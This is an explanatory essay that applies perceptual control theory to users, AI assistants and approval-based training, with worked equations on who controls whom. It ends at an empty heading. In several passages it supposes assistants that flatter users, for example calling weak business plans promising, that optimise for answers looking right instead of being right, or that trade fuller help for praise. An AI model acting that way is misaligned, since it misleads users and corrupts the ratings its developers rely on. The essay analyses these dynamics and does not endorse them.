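# Human and AI assistant as interacting controllers, and who ends up controlling whom

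## Control of perception, and training an assistant on approval

The control engineer William T. Powers began developing perceptual control theory (PCT), a theory of behaviour, in the 1950s and first published it, with two colleagues, in 1960. Its central claim is that people and other animals act to keep their perceptions near values they set themselves. Someone who feels cold may put on a jumper, shut a window or turn up the heating. These actions have little in common except that they leave the person feeling warm enough.

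An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude also depends on what people perceive, because its developer trains it partly on human approval. People compare or rate answers based on how the answers look to them, and training makes the kinds they favour more frequent. So a person who uses an assistant to bring some perception closer to what she wants is working with a system shaped by the perceptions of raters and earlier users. Her efforts and the assistant's training often favour the same result. They can also favour different results, when an answer looks right but is not, or when she slowly comes to want whatever the assistant supplies.

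Nobody appears to have published a full application of PCT to assistants trained on approval. Control loops and approval training have separate literatures, and any account that joins them is for now an illustration.

### The control loop

A control system keeps a quantity, called the controlled variable, near a chosen value by counteracting whatever would move it. In a heated room, the controlled variable is the temperature. A sensor turns the temperature into a signal, called the perception. The dial sets the reference, which is the value at which the system acts to keep the perception. A comparator subtracts the perception from the reference to get the error, which drives the output, in this case heat from a radiator. The heat warms the air, which changes the perception, and this path from output back to perception is called feedback. Disturbances are influences on the temperature other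 than the system's own action, such as frost outside or a crowd of guests inside.

A driver on a windy motorway forms a loop with the same parts. She sees where the car sits in its lane, wants it in the middle, and turns the wheel according to the gap between the two. The steering gear and tyres then move the car, which changes what she sees. A gust of wind is a disturbance, and she can correct for it without feeling or measuring it, because she only has to see that the car has drifted.

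A little algebra shows what such a loop achieves once it has settled. Let r be the reference, p the perception and G the loop gain, which measures how strongly the system acts for a given error, counted all the way round the loop. Let D be the disturbance in units of perception, that is, the value p would take if the system did nothing. Then p = G(r − p) + D, and solving for p gives

p = G/(1+G) · r + D/(1+G)

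Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, derive a version with a separate constant for each part of the loop and call it the most important equation in the theory. Take a night so cold that the unheated room would fall to −10 degrees, with the dial at 20 and a gain of 50. The first term is 50/51 × 20, about 19.6. The second is −10/51, about −0.2. The room settles at about 19.4 degrees, and the remaining error of 0.6, multiplied by the gain, accounts for the 29.4 degrees of warming that the radiator supplies. With a gain of only 5 the room would settle at 15. (The equation describes a heater whose output is proportional to the error. Many household thermostats simply switch on and off, and behave like this only roughly.)

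If the night turns milder and D rises from −10 to 0, the room warms by only 0.2 degrees, while the radiator's contribution falls by 9.8. In a loop with high gain, the reference determines the perception and the disturbance determines the action. An observer who watched only the weather and the radiator would mistake cold for a stimulus and heat for a response, and would learn about the walls and the radiator but almost nothing about the dial. Powers and colleagues call this mistake the behavioural illusion. A similar mistake is possible with an assistant, because a person's requests may change from day to day as the obstacles change, even though she still wants the same thing.

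Marken notes in *The Study of Living Control Systems* that a loop with more gain must respond more slowly if it is to control properly. The equation applies only to the perception. If a draught chills the sensor, the loop will overheat the room with no sign of error. In Marken's example, a pilot controls the pitch and roll shown on her instruments. The aircraft's actual motion is a side effect of that control, usually a welcome one because the instruments usually track the aircraft.

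One of Powers's computer demonstrations shows the same thing with hand movements. The participant uses a mouse to guide a white dot around the sides of a red rectangle. The program alters the link between mouse and dot so that the hand has to move in an almost perfect circle to produce the rectangle. Participants control what they see well, but they wrongly believe that they are moving the mouse in a rectangle, and the impression stays with them even after they learn the truth.

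### What Powers added

Engineers formalised negative feedback in the 1930s, and after the Second World War researchers used it to study pilots and other operators of machines. These researchers took the reference from the task, so a gunner's reference was to hit the target. Powers placed the reference inside the organism. In his account, a person acts on the gap between what she wants and what she perceives, neither of which is in the environment. Marken thinks taking the reference from the task is harmless if the aim is only to land the shell in the right spot, but a serious error if the aim is to understand the gunner. Parker (2018), in *An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach*, reviewed experiments in which people agreed to keep a cursor exactly on a target. When researchers let the reference vary in their models, the best-fitting value was not zero,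 which meant that participants were keeping the cursor slightly off the target.

The second addition is a hierarchy. Spinal reflexes automatically resist any disturbance to a limb, so Powers asked how the brain can move the limb without the reflexes resisting. He proposed that the brain changes the reflex's reference, and the reflex then moves the limb. He applied this idea at every level. The output of a higher loop is the reference of the loops beneath it, and only the lowest loops work the muscles. PCT currently has eleven proposed levels, which Powers and colleagues call tentative, running from intensity and sensation at the bottom through relationships, sequences and programs to principles and "system concepts" such as physics or the self. For example, a woman who thinks of herself as reliable may hold to a principle of meeting deadlines. That principle sets a reference for finishing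 a report by Friday, which in turn sets one for getting a usable draft out of an assistant this afternoon. In the theory, the most common form of inner conflict occurs when two higher loops send different references to the same lower one.

Reorganization, the third addition, accounts for learning. Powers took the idea from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Heredity sets the references for variables vital to the organism, such as core body temperature. When one of these variables stays in error, the control systems themselves start changing at random. They may acquire new perceptions to control, or new links between levels. The changes stop when an arrangement happens to bring the variable back to its reference, so that arrangement persists.

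Powers and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement, the principle that an animal repeats whatever brought it a reward. They cite experiments with rats that had to get all their food by pressing a lever. When the requirement rose from 20 presses per gram to 1,000, the rats pressed more and went on eating 20 to 25 grams a day. A simple reading of reinforcement predicts less pressing as the reward for each press shrinks. The rats behaved as if food intake were the controlled variable and pressing the means of controlling it. If PCT is right about this, lasting error changes a person, while developers change an assistant by applying reward. A person who feels no error would then have no pressure to reorganize, whatever the true state of her affairs.

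### Finding out what a system controls

Because references are inside the system, an observer has to infer them, and behaviour is a poor guide. William James made the underlying point in 1890 by comparing iron filings moving towards a magnet with Romeo moving towards Juliet. The two movements look similar until something blocks the way, when the filings stop at a card placed in front of the magnet but Romeo climbs a wall to reach Juliet.

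PCT researchers turned this into a procedure called the test for the controlled variable. The researcher guesses which variable the system controls and applies a disturbance that should move it. If the variable moves as much as it would without control, the guess is wrong. If the system's actions cancel the disturbance, the guess is probably right, and the researcher then tests close alternatives.

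In the best-known example, described by Powers and colleagues and credited to a 1983 publication by Richard, researchers tested whether beavers control the sound of rushing water. They played the sound through a loudspeaker, and the beavers piled mud on it. Gizmodo's *How to manipulate a beaver* credits similar experiments to Wilsson. In one variation, he ran a clear, silent outflow pipe through the burrow, so that the beavers could see water escaping, and played the sound of running water somewhere else. The beavers covered the loudspeaker and did not plug the leak. In a river, blocking the flow both silences the water and preserves the pond, but in Wilsson's experiment these required different actions, and the beavers acted to stop the noise.

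Another demonstration shows why ordinary correlations mislead. A ball on a screen drifts sideways, changes shape and tilts, with a separate random disturbance driving each change. Moving the mouse affects all three aspects equally. The participant silently picks one aspect and holds it steady for a minute. The computer almost always identifies her choice by finding the aspect least correlated with the mouse. Her movements cancel the variation in the aspect she controls, so it shows little correlation with the mouse, while the two aspects she ignores move with it.

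The variable a person controls may not be the obvious one. People who keep a cursor level with a target seem to control the vertical distance between the two, but they could equally be controlling the angle. Widening the sideways gap between cursor and target changes the angle but not the vertical distance. When two people tried the task at various gaps, their accuracy fell as a model that controls the angle predicts. The test doesn't require a nervous system, so a researcher could apply it to an assistant by disturbing the user's approval and the user's actual success separately and watching which one the assistant's behaviour restores.

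### How good the evidence is

The strongest support comes from tracking tasks. In a one-minute run that Powers and colleagues report, the root-mean-square distance between the person's cursor and the target was 10% of the target's range. A simulated control loop's cursor differed from the person's by only 3.6%, so the simulation must have reproduced some of the person's mistakes. It included a delay of roughly 133 milliseconds between input and output, without which the difference grew to 6%.

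In *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity and parameter consistency*, Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017) fitted a control loop with four adjustable numbers (gain, delay, damping and reference) to each of 20 adults. A week later, the simulated cursor positions still differed from the participants' actual ones by about 2% of the target's range. But a model that simply stayed on the target would also have come fairly close, because the researchers had picked a difficulty at which each participant stayed within 3% of the target. Fitting the model to the individual also improved its predictions very little. In the first round of checks, a participant's own model missed by 2.05% on average and other people's models by 2.11%, a tiny but statistically reliable difference.

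By 2020, only thirteen published tracking studies had simulated people with a PCT model, with 53 participants in total. According to Parker's review, these studies show that people control perceptions against disturbances, but they leave gaps. None had adequately compared PCT with models that combine feedback and feedforward, meaning action computed in advance. Hardly any had used predictable targets, which people can follow without lag but a simple loop with a realistic delay cannot. None had modelled reorganization. *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control* (Parker, Weightman and colleagues, 2020) addresses predictable targets. It proposes that a target's speed biases where people see it, which would let a feedback loop keep up without a predictive model of the world.

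*A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015) describes examples beyond tracking tasks. A simulated baseball fielder reaches the ball by controlling two features of its image, with no knowledge of the physics of flight. Rats and cockroaches dodge in varied ways to keep a minimum distance from another animal trying to steal their food. Both examples still involve movement through space.

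The evidence for the upper levels of the hierarchy is thin. In *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013) asked sixteen students to control a shape, a motion or a sequence in the same animated display. Parker reports that reaction times were longer for the higher-order perceptions, although the response was always a key press. That agrees with the hierarchy, but almost any theory of perception would predict that a sequence takes longer to recognise than a shape. Claims about abstract variables are also hard to refute. If a disturbance to someone's "honesty" goes uncorrected, a defender of the theory can always reply that she was controlling something else, such as her reputation. The dealings between a person and an assistant mostly concern goals at these levels, so PCT's precision in tracking does not carry over to them. The logic of the loop still applies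 to any system that actually acts to reduce its own error.

Wilson (2016), in *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory*, agrees that behaviour is closed-loop control but thinks PCT is not worth pursuing. He counts a handful of people working on it and suspects it has made no progress because it offers no guide to discovery. He argues that it has no theory of what information an organism can pick up in a given task, so modellers choose whichever variables they like. His example is rhythmic movement of both hands. People who move their hands in opposition tend to slip into symmetry as they speed up, but Marken's model does not reproduce the switch. Wilson thinks this is because the model controls variables that people do not.

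Marken answered in the comments that the equations constrain the theory severely, and that PCT gives researchers a clear task, which is to find the controlled variables. Another defender named researchers in several fields whom Wilson had passed over, and offered the eleven levels as a list of the kinds of variable to look for. The reply answers the charge that the theory is untestable, at least for movement, but is less effective against the complaint about guidance. Powers and colleagues write that hypotheses come from trying to see the behaviour from the organism's perspective. This is sensible advice, but researchers must still rely mostly on imagination to find hypotheses. Anyone who uses PCT to think about assistants has the same problem. They can use the theory to test whether a user controls for a correct answer, for reassurance or for finishing by five o'clock, but not to know beforehand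 that these are the candidates.

The main rival among theories of the same type is active inference, which grew out of neuroscience and the work of Karl Friston. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems composed of humans and AIs, explains it in an interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When prediction and input disagree, it can revise the prediction or act to make the input match. Someone who predicts a cup of tea in her hand reaches for the cup. The brain never revises certain predictions to fit the evidence, such as those about body temperature, and these play the role that references play in PCT.

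*Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) describes the practical differences between active inference and PCT. An agent in active inference has a model of how its surroundings will change and scores possible actions by the futures they lead to. Its goal is a distribution of preferred states, whereas a goal in PCT is a single value. The paper quotes a textbook in which Parr and colleagues say that action control in active inference has anticipatory aspects that PCT lacks. PCT's advocates would object a little, since Mansell and Carey mention an "imagination mode" in which a control system runs on remembered perceptions, which allows for planning, but planning is an addition to PCT, whereas it is central to active inference.

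Murray-Smith and colleagues also come closest to describing a person and an assistant, since they treat computer use as mutual control, with each side acting on the other's input. Their paper is theoretical and reports no implementation or results. PCT is useful for studying who controls whom because a few lines of algebra show where two coupled loops will settle. It is weaker at describing the machine, because a language model is a predictor, and an assistant may act on approval it expects as well as approval it has received.

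### How developers train an assistant on approval

Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text by training on a very large collection of documents. Before training it on approval, they usually train it on examples of good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing the text.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request. A person, either a paid rater or an ordinary user, picks the better one. Sometimes she gives a single answer a mark or a thumbs-up instead.
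2. From many such judgements the developer trains a second network, the preference model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a score s. In the usual set-up the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that about 73% of judgements should favour A, and a lead of two points about 88%.
3. In reinforcement learning the assistant then writes a great many new answers, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually limits how far the assistant may drift from the model it started as.

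Some methods skip the separate preference model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. Either way, the person in the first step judges the answers on her screen. She may check a fact or run a piece of code, but she seldom sees what would happen if someone followed the advice. If there is a preference model, it learns to predict her verdicts, and in the third step the assistant trains on those predictions, while nobody looks at most of its answers.

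Approval is no longer the only training signal. Developers also write principles for an assistant's conduct and have a model judge answers against them. For mathematics and programming, they use automatic checks, such as comparing a result with the known solution or running a program against a set of tests. These checks measure the condition itself rather than anyone's impression of it, though only for what the tests cover. Advice, explanation, comfort and much ordinary writing have no such check, so training still relies on some judgement of how good the answer seems.

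Training can be described as a control loop in which the score is the perception and changes to the weights are the output. Unlike a thermostat, which stops heating at 20 degrees, reinforcement learning pushes the score upwards with no target value at which it stops. One can treat it as a loop whose reference is above the highest possible score, so some error always remains and training continues until the penalty on drift or the end of the run stops it.

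### Three loops at three speeds

Talk of "the assistant" seeking approval runs together processes that take place at very different speeds.

| Loop | Time for one round | What changes | What feeds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Seconds to minutes | The person's messages and the assistant's answers | What each side has just written |
| Training run | Days to months | The assistant's weights | Ratings, preference scores, automatic checks |
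| Developer's decisions | Weeks to years | Which model is on offer, and how the next one learns | Test results, usage, complaints, revenue, the law |

In the conversation, the person is a controller in PCT's full sense, because she has her own reference, sees how far the answer falls short of it, and writes again. The assistant's answers are part of her feedback path, as the steering gear is part of a driver's. The assistant also adjusts, because her earlier messages are part of its input, but its weights usually stay fixed while it talks. It receives no score during the conversation, so it has only the tendencies left by earlier scores and any signs of pleasure or annoyance it can read in her words. Kulveit makes a related point in his interview with Filan, that a model's answers change the world but the path from those changes back to the model's learning is slow or not properly closed.

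An individual user has almost no influence over the training run, where the assistant's weights change. Her thumbs-down is one of a very large number of judgements, and it affects the assistant only if the developer collects and uses it. The people whose approval counts most may be paid raters with no stake in her problem.

The developer's control loop sets the target for the training run, much as a higher level sets the reference for a lower one in Powers's hierarchy. The developer does this by deciding whose approval to collect, how to weigh it against principles and tests, and when a model is fit for release. The developer does not set the user's references, at least not directly.

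Suppose an assistant tends to call weak business plans promising, and raters like to hear it. A user who distrusts the praise can ask for objections and get them within a minute. But the assistant will still have the same tendency with the next user, and will keep it until someone at the developer notices it, counts it as an error and trains a new version.

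## Steering someone's actions through what they care about

In PCT, an assistant can affect what people do without controlling it. Powers defined control in *Social Control* (1992), an email discussion between Bourbon, Cziko and colleagues. If A controls B, then A determines the state in which B stays, and whenever something disturbs B, A changes its own actions so that B hardly changes. Powers doubted that society controls anyone's thoughts in this sense. If he changed his mind, he said, nobody would act to change it back, and he could not see how society would know that he had changed it.

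Nobody controls everything about another person, so it is clearer to say that A controls something about B, such as where B stands, what B buys or what B thinks of A. A controls that thing if A's actions keep it near A's reference despite disturbances, including B's own efforts to change it. A shopkeeper who puts up a poster and sells more umbrellas has influenced her customers. If she also watches the sales figures, changes the poster or the price whenever they drop, and sees them recover, she controls her sales. The test for the controlled variable, which also works for animals such as beavers, is to disturb that thing and see whether A restores it.

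Marken uses the same standard against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who held that a trainer and a pigeon control each other because food affects what the pigeon does and the pigeon's behaviour affects when the trainer gives food. If each merely reacted to the other, Marken argues, a small accident could turn the figure of eight the trainer wanted into a zero, and nothing would correct it. He thinks the two can control each other only if they are trying to cooperate or if they control different variables, as when the trainer controls how fast the pigeon pecks and the pigeon controls how much food it gets. Even then, the trainer may demand a rate that the pigeon cannot manage.

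### Actions are easier to control than perceptions

A person's actions are usually the easiest thing about her to control, because she lets them vary to keep what she cares about steady. A driver cares where the car is and hardly notices the angle of the wheel. Anyone who could produce gusts of wind at will could control how she turned the wheel, and she would still keep the car in its lane.

The equation for the heated room can illustrate this. The radiator's contribution is the gain times the error, G(r − p), and substituting the settled value of p gives

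contribution = G/(1+G) · (r − D)

With high gain, this is close to r − D, so someone who knows the reference and can choose the disturbance can choose the action. At the earlier gain of 50, a prankster who let in enough cold air to lower D by 10 degrees would make the radiator supply 9.8 degrees more warming. The room would cool by only 0.2 degrees, which the people in it are unlikely to notice.

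Controlling what someone perceives is harder if she already controls that perception, because she will counteract the change as she would any other disturbance. The two controllers are then in conflict unless they want the perception to have the same value. But she does not resist changes to things she does not control. And if the other controller can change her evidence about something without changing the thing itself, she may perceive no error.

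### The sheepdog and the stray

Marken built an online simulation, *Behavioral Control*, to show one system controlling another's behaviour without disrupting the other's control. The player moves a sheepdog left and right at the top of the screen. A stray sheep wanders above a herd at the bottom, and the player has to keep it close to the others. The dog cannot touch the stray, but the program makes the stray keep a shoot of grass between itself and the dog. When the dog moves to one side, the stray has to move to bring the shoot back between them.

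The dog controls the stray's position, using the herd's position as its reference. The stray controls the distance it sees between the grass and the dog. Both have to deal with disturbances. The dog's movements disturb the stray's view, the herd drifts, and the stray's own reference drifts too. The stray sometimes wants the dog right behind the shoot and sometimes tolerates it a little to one side.

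After about 40 seconds the program scores them both. One score is the typical distance between the variable and its reference, which should be under 35 pixels. The other, stability, is the variation that the disturbances would cause in an uncontrolled variable divided by the variation that actually occurred. A value near 1 means no control, and Marken counts anything above 2 as good. With practice, a player can get good scores for the dog and the stray in the same run. If the player then leaves the dog still for a whole run, the stray's scores stay about the same, so being herded doesn't reduce its control over its view.

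The dog and the stray don't conflict because the stray has no reference for where it stands. Its position is only a means of keeping the grass in line, as the angle of the wheel is for the driver. A stray that also wanted to stay beside a particular patch of clover would resist once the dog tried to move it away. The two would also conflict if the dog insisted on standing in plain view, since both would then be trying to control the same thing. Marken warns that conflict is likely whenever a controller ignores the other's goals, and advises people to seek cooperation instead.

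The simulation proves that harmless steering is possible, but not that it is common. The stray has one goal, never learns, and cannot object. People have many goals at once, and two demonstrations in *Portable PCT Demonstrations* (1993), by Clark, Cziko and colleagues, show why this matters. Gary Cziko asks an audience to close one eye and line up a fingertip with his hand. When he moves his hand, all of theirs follow. He then asks them to shout the name of the university's football team, and nobody makes a sound. He thinks the audience wants to cooperate, but that shouting in a classroom would create more error for them than ignoring him does. In the same discussion, Marken notes that people who follow a moving finger do not feel controlled until the movement threatens something else they care about, for example by leading their own finger towards a hot soldering iron.

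### Setting and getting goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They avoid speaking of a controller and a "control-ee" because they think such talk hides the setting of goals and assumes an asymmetry that may not exist. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, since it will happen whatever anyone does. The test for the controlled variable also excludes the sunrise, for much the same reason.

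Powers's definition concerns whether A is holding something about B in place, while Chin and colleagues' concerns whether B can still choose what she wants and get it. Both conditions hold in the simulation, because the dog controls where the stray stands and the stray still gets the view it wants. Both can also fail. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control to AI without any AI gaining it, for instance when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court.

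The definitions also disagree about what a goal is. Chin and colleagues treat it as a desired state of the world, whereas Powers's perceptual control theory (PCT) treats it as a desired perception. Someone who mistakenly perceives the world to be as they want it would therefore be controlling successfully under PCT, but not under Chin and colleagues' definition.

### Why the goal is hard to see

Steering someone through what she cares about requires knowing what that is. The favourite demonstration in PCT of how difficult this can be uses two rubber bands knotted together. In the version Runkel (2003) describes in *Do it yourself*, one person, the controller, hooks a finger through one end and keeps the knot over a dot on the table while the experimenter slowly moves the other end. Whenever the experimenter pulls back or circles left, the controller does the same. An onlooker would probably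 say that the controller is copying the experimenter, and might never notice that the knot stays still.

An experimenter who knows that the controller is keeping the knot over the dot can steer her hand. BluWiki's *Perceptual control theory/Demonstrations* suggests putting a pen through her loop and moving the other end so that she writes a word, although she is only trying to keep the knot in place. To show the limit of this power, the demonstrator announces that she must pay for every second her hand spends over a certain spot. This gives her a goal for the position of her hand, which she had no reason to mind before.

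In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) measured how often people miss the real goal. They showed viewers a 32-second video of two people drawing on a whiteboard with pens looped through the knotted bands, and asked what the person on the left had been told to do. The instruction was to keep the knot over a dot. In the first study, none of 102 visitors to university open days gave the right answer. Viewers said the person was copying or mirroring the other, or drawing something, such as a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing.

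The second study ran online, and this time the introduction mentioned the knot. Of the 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before, 26 (13%) identified the goal. After the researchers suggested the goal and the viewers watched again, 139 of the 203 found it likely, so most people could recognise the goal even though they had not thought of it themselves.

In the third study, the researchers told 40 people to watch the knot closely and 39 to watch the pen of the person on the left. Five in the knot group and four in the pen group named the goal. This suggests that people do not miss the goal simply because they look in the wrong place. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because the knot group rated their time watching the knot at an average of only 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and their time watching the pen at 4.3. A study of 79 people could also miss a moderate benefit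 from watching the knot. All three studies used the same video of an unusual task, so they do not show how often people misread each other in ordinary life.

The researchers also built a computer model designed only to keep the knot in place. Its pen traced almost the same pattern as the real one, with a correlation of 0.98 and an error of about 3% of the pen's range. The fit was best when the model held the knot slightly to one side of the dot. The researchers put this down to the person's angle of view, which made the knot look right to him in that position.

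The model shows that the kangaroos could be a by-product of keeping the knot at zero, but the fit alone doesn't establish that this was the goal. In the model's equations, the knot's position is the sum of the two pens' positions, so keeping the knot at zero means moving one pen exactly opposite to the other. Someone told to mirror the other pen would move the same way. The researchers could be sure of the goal because they knew the instruction.

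A viewer without that knowledge has to interfere to find out. Runkel suggests hiding the experimenter's hand behind cardboard, which would stop someone who is copying the hand but not someone who is watching the knot. BluWiki describes a variation in which the experimenter keeps that hand still and pulls the band with a string. The controller responds to the string, although the hand she seemed to be copying has not moved.

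Finding out what someone cares about can take a while, even by interfering. In the coin game, which Powers describes in *Portable PCT Demonstrations*, one player arranges four coins to fit a secret pattern and the other moves them to see which changes the first player corrects. Powers says that a newcomer may need half an hour to discover "at least one right angle". A guess can also pass every test and still not match how the first player sees the pattern, as when one calls it a zigzag and the other calls it an N on its side.

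Neither party to an exchange can tell what the other's goal is from actions alone. A developer who sees only thumbs-up ratings does not know what people were trying to get by giving them. Likewise, if an assistant agrees with a user when she is right, she cannot tell whether its training favoured true answers or agreeable ones.

### Two people, one cursor

People often coordinate without solving this problem. *Invitation to the Dance* (Bourbon, 1990) compared one person moving a cursor with one handle, one person using two handles, and two people using two handles on the same cursor. Control theory accurately predicted the results. Bourbon also showed that two people pursuing different outcomes, or one person pursuing two outcomes at once, can produce coordinated movement.

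The prediction is more impressive if it follows the method that Bourbon and Powers (1993) describe in *Models and their worlds* for one person working alone. They fit the model to a simple task, then keep its numbers fixed while they change the task, for example by making the target move irregularly or by adding a disturbance to the cursor. The model could fail at each step, and it did fail in a related experiment by Marken and Powers. When the link between handle and cursor reversed without warning, the person and the model both lost control for about 0.4 seconds, but only the person recovered. Marken and Powers had to add a second level of control to the model.

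In a model of this kind, each person's handle is only a disturbance to the other, and neither needs to know what the other wants. Runkel gives an everyday example in which four people each hold a rubber band tied to one corner of a loop. When asked to make a square, they quickly do so without talking, although every movement by one of them disturbs the other three. However, people do seem to take their partners into account, whereas a plain pair of control loops has nothing that could represent a partner. *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions* reports an experiment in which pairs shared control of a cursor, and even their fast, involuntary corrections depended on what the partner was trying to do.

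### Contingencies

Much of what shapes people's behaviour isn't aimed at anyone in particular. *On Kent McClelland's paper about social power* (Powers, 1993) borrows Skinner's word "contingency" for a link between an act and its consequence. Some contingencies are natural, such as the damage to a car that hits a tree. People create others when they choose where to build roads or arrest anyone who drives too fast. Someone who opens a bagel shop creates one too, because anyone who walks in and pays the price gets a bagel. The shop doesn't make anyone want a bagel, and a customer is free to buy one and throw it away.

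In PCT terms, a contingency is part of the path from a person's actions back to her perceptions. It limits how she can get what she wants but doesn't set a reference for her, and Powers concluded that contingencies in themselves never control behaviour. The sociologist Kent McClelland agreed, but pointed out that those who arrange contingencies have more power than those who merely live with them. The arrangers are also controlling their own perceptions of social order and material well-being. Chin and colleagues go further and count setting suitable constraints and incentives as indirect control.

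Powers added that a contingency becomes part of an attempt at control when people use it as a threat or a promise. One way to tell whether someone is attempting control is to watch what they do when the other person ignores the offer. The owner of an ordinary bagel shop does nothing if a passer-by walks on, but an owner who follows him down the street, cutting the price until he buys, is trying to control his actions.

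It also matters whether the person can go elsewhere. In *Social Control*, Powers remarks that you cannot reward someone who knows how to get the reward without your permission, so anyone who wants to control people with rewards has to be the only source, or at least the easiest. Marken uses his own job as an example. The company gets him to do work he would not otherwise choose, he gets money, and both put up with a little error. If it were the only company in town and insisted on a way of working he disliked, the exchange would become a conflict.

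### Approval as something a person does

Rating an answer, choosing between two answers and giving a thumbs-up are all actions, and people vary their actions to get what they want. A user who writes "too long, try again" is withholding approval to get a shorter answer. A paid rater who picks the better of two answers may want to help improve the assistant, but she also wants to earn her fee and finish the batch. People therefore use approval much as a driver uses the steering wheel, adjusting it to keep the car in its lane.

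Training that raises approval steers what raters do. Whether the assistant also controls approval in Powers's sense, by counteracting disturbances to it, depends on which of its feedback loops is tested. If raters became stricter overnight, scores would fall. Further training on the new ratings would then change the answers until the scores recovered, as far as the model's abilities allowed, so the training run would pass the test for control. In a single conversation, where it receives no score, the assistant passes only if it changes its answers to win back a user who seems displeased.

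Steering of this kind is harmless when the only way to get a person's approval is to give her what she wants. Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula, checks its total against one she already knows, and only then presses thumbs-up. Training on ratings from people like her can raise the score only by producing formulas that work, so the developer gets her approval and she gets the right total. If she presses thumbs-up because the formula looks professional, training can also raise the score by making formulas look professional, and her approval no longer guarantees a correct total.

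A user has little incentive to rate an assistant's answers carefully, since her own rating changes almost nothing for her. The rating button works like one of Powers's contingencies. If she presses it, her verdict may end up in the training data, and if she ignores it, she loses nothing. That would change if an assistant gave fuller help to users who praised it. It would then be promising better help in return for praise, and the promise would most influence people who couldn't get the answer elsewhere.

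Approval is also safer to reward than some other actions. People tend to approve when little error remains, but they often send another message because something is still missing. A developer who rewarded the number of messages would favour assistants that left people slightly short of what they came for. Those assistants would be more like the sheepdog, which gets the stray to move by disturbing its view.

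## Two controllers acting on one variable

The sheepdog and the stray get along because they control different things. When two controllers act on the same variable but have different targets for it, neither can reduce its error without increasing the other's. Adding a second controller to the heated-room equation shows where the variable will settle and how hard each controller will work.

Suppose a woman and a writing assistant both edit a company newsletter. Let q be its formality, from 0 for chatty to 10 for very formal. She wants 0, while the assistant has instructions that make it edit towards 10. Each side's output (o₁ for her, o₂ for the assistant) is its push on the formality, and d stands for everything else that affects it, such as a colleague's contributions. The pushes add up:

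q = o₁ + o₂ + d

Each output is the gain multiplied by the error, so o₁ = G₁(r₁ − q) and o₂ = G₂(r₂ − q). Substituting these and solving for q gives

q = (G₁r₁ + G₂r₂ + d)/(1 + G₁ + G₂)

Formality doesn't come in such units, so the numbers are only an illustration. With no disturbance and a gain of 10 on each side, q is 100/21, or 4.76. She pushes with −47.6 and the assistant with +52.4, so their combined effort of about 100 units moves the newsletter by less than 5. If the assistant's gain is 100, q rises to 9.01. She now pushes almost twice as hard, but the newsletter ends up much further from what she wants.

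The equation also shows how much each party controls the newsletter, measured by how far q moves when that party changes its reference by one unit. The woman's share is G₁/(1 + G₁ + G₂).

| Her gain | Assistant's gain | Formality (q) | Her output | Assistant's output | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0 | 0 | None | 0.91 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.76 | −47.6 | +52.4 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.01 | −90.1 | +99.1 | 0.09 |
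| 100 | 100 | 4.98 | −497.5 | +502.5 | 0.50 |

Her share of control doesn't determine whether she is satisfied. If the assistant also edited towards 0, the newsletter would be exactly as chatty as she likes, even if her share of control were only 0.09. She would discover how little control she had only if she changed her mind and asked for something more formal.

### A compromise that looks like a goal

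The sociologist Kent McClelland demonstrated this kind of conflict in 1993 with two simulated controllers. The psychologist Taylor explains in *Powers of Perceptual Control* (2023) that the pair looks like a single controller to an outsider who pushes on the contested variable. This virtual controller's gain is the sum of the two real gains, and its reference, called the virtual reference level, lies between the two real references. For the newsletter with equal gains, the virtual controller has a gain of 20 and a reference of 5, and q settles slightly below 5 for the same reason that the heated room settled slightly below 20 degrees.

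The test for the controlled variable would be misleading here. If a colleague made the newsletter more formal, something would pull it back towards 5, and he might conclude that somebody wanted it moderately formal. A developer who looked only at finished newsletters could make the same mistake and train the next assistant to aim for 5.

McClelland's account of social power is based on the opposite case, in which people's goals align. In the model, the gains of people who share a reference add together. If the woman and the assistant both want 10, each pushes with 4.76 and the newsletter reaches 9.52. Either of them alone would have to push with 9.09, and the newsletter would reach only 9.09.

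Aligned controllers have much more power when there are many of them. If 99 people want 10, one wants 0 and all have a gain of 10, the variable settles at 9.89. The dissenter pushes with −98.9 and each of the others with about 1.1. She works roughly ninety times as hard as any of them but has a share of 0.01. During training, a user who gives a thumbs-down to a style most raters like is in a similar position, except that she can't keep pushing.

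Taylor argues that a contested variable is steadier than it would be if either party had full control of it, although both put out more effort than they would alone. The algebra supports the claim about steadiness, since a disturbance of 10 moves the newsletter by 0.91 when the woman edits alone and by 0.48 when the assistant, also with a gain of 10, edits against her. But the newsletter would also move by 0.48 if the two agreed, because the references don't appear in that part of the equation. In this model, the steadiness comes from having two controllers, and their disagreement adds only wasted effort.

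Taylor argues more broadly that other control systems can use whatever a conflict holds steady. He thinks the harm depends on how strong a conflict is and where it occurs, and that a mild one may strengthen the whole arrangement, as carbon atoms toughen steel. In a discussion published in *Closed Loop* (Ford, Forssell and colleagues, 1993), Marken, who dislikes economic competition, similarly concedes that two companies fighting over market share may improve their widgets faster than they otherwise would. The customers benefit, but he worries about the losers, who have goals of their own.

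### Why good controllers fight harder

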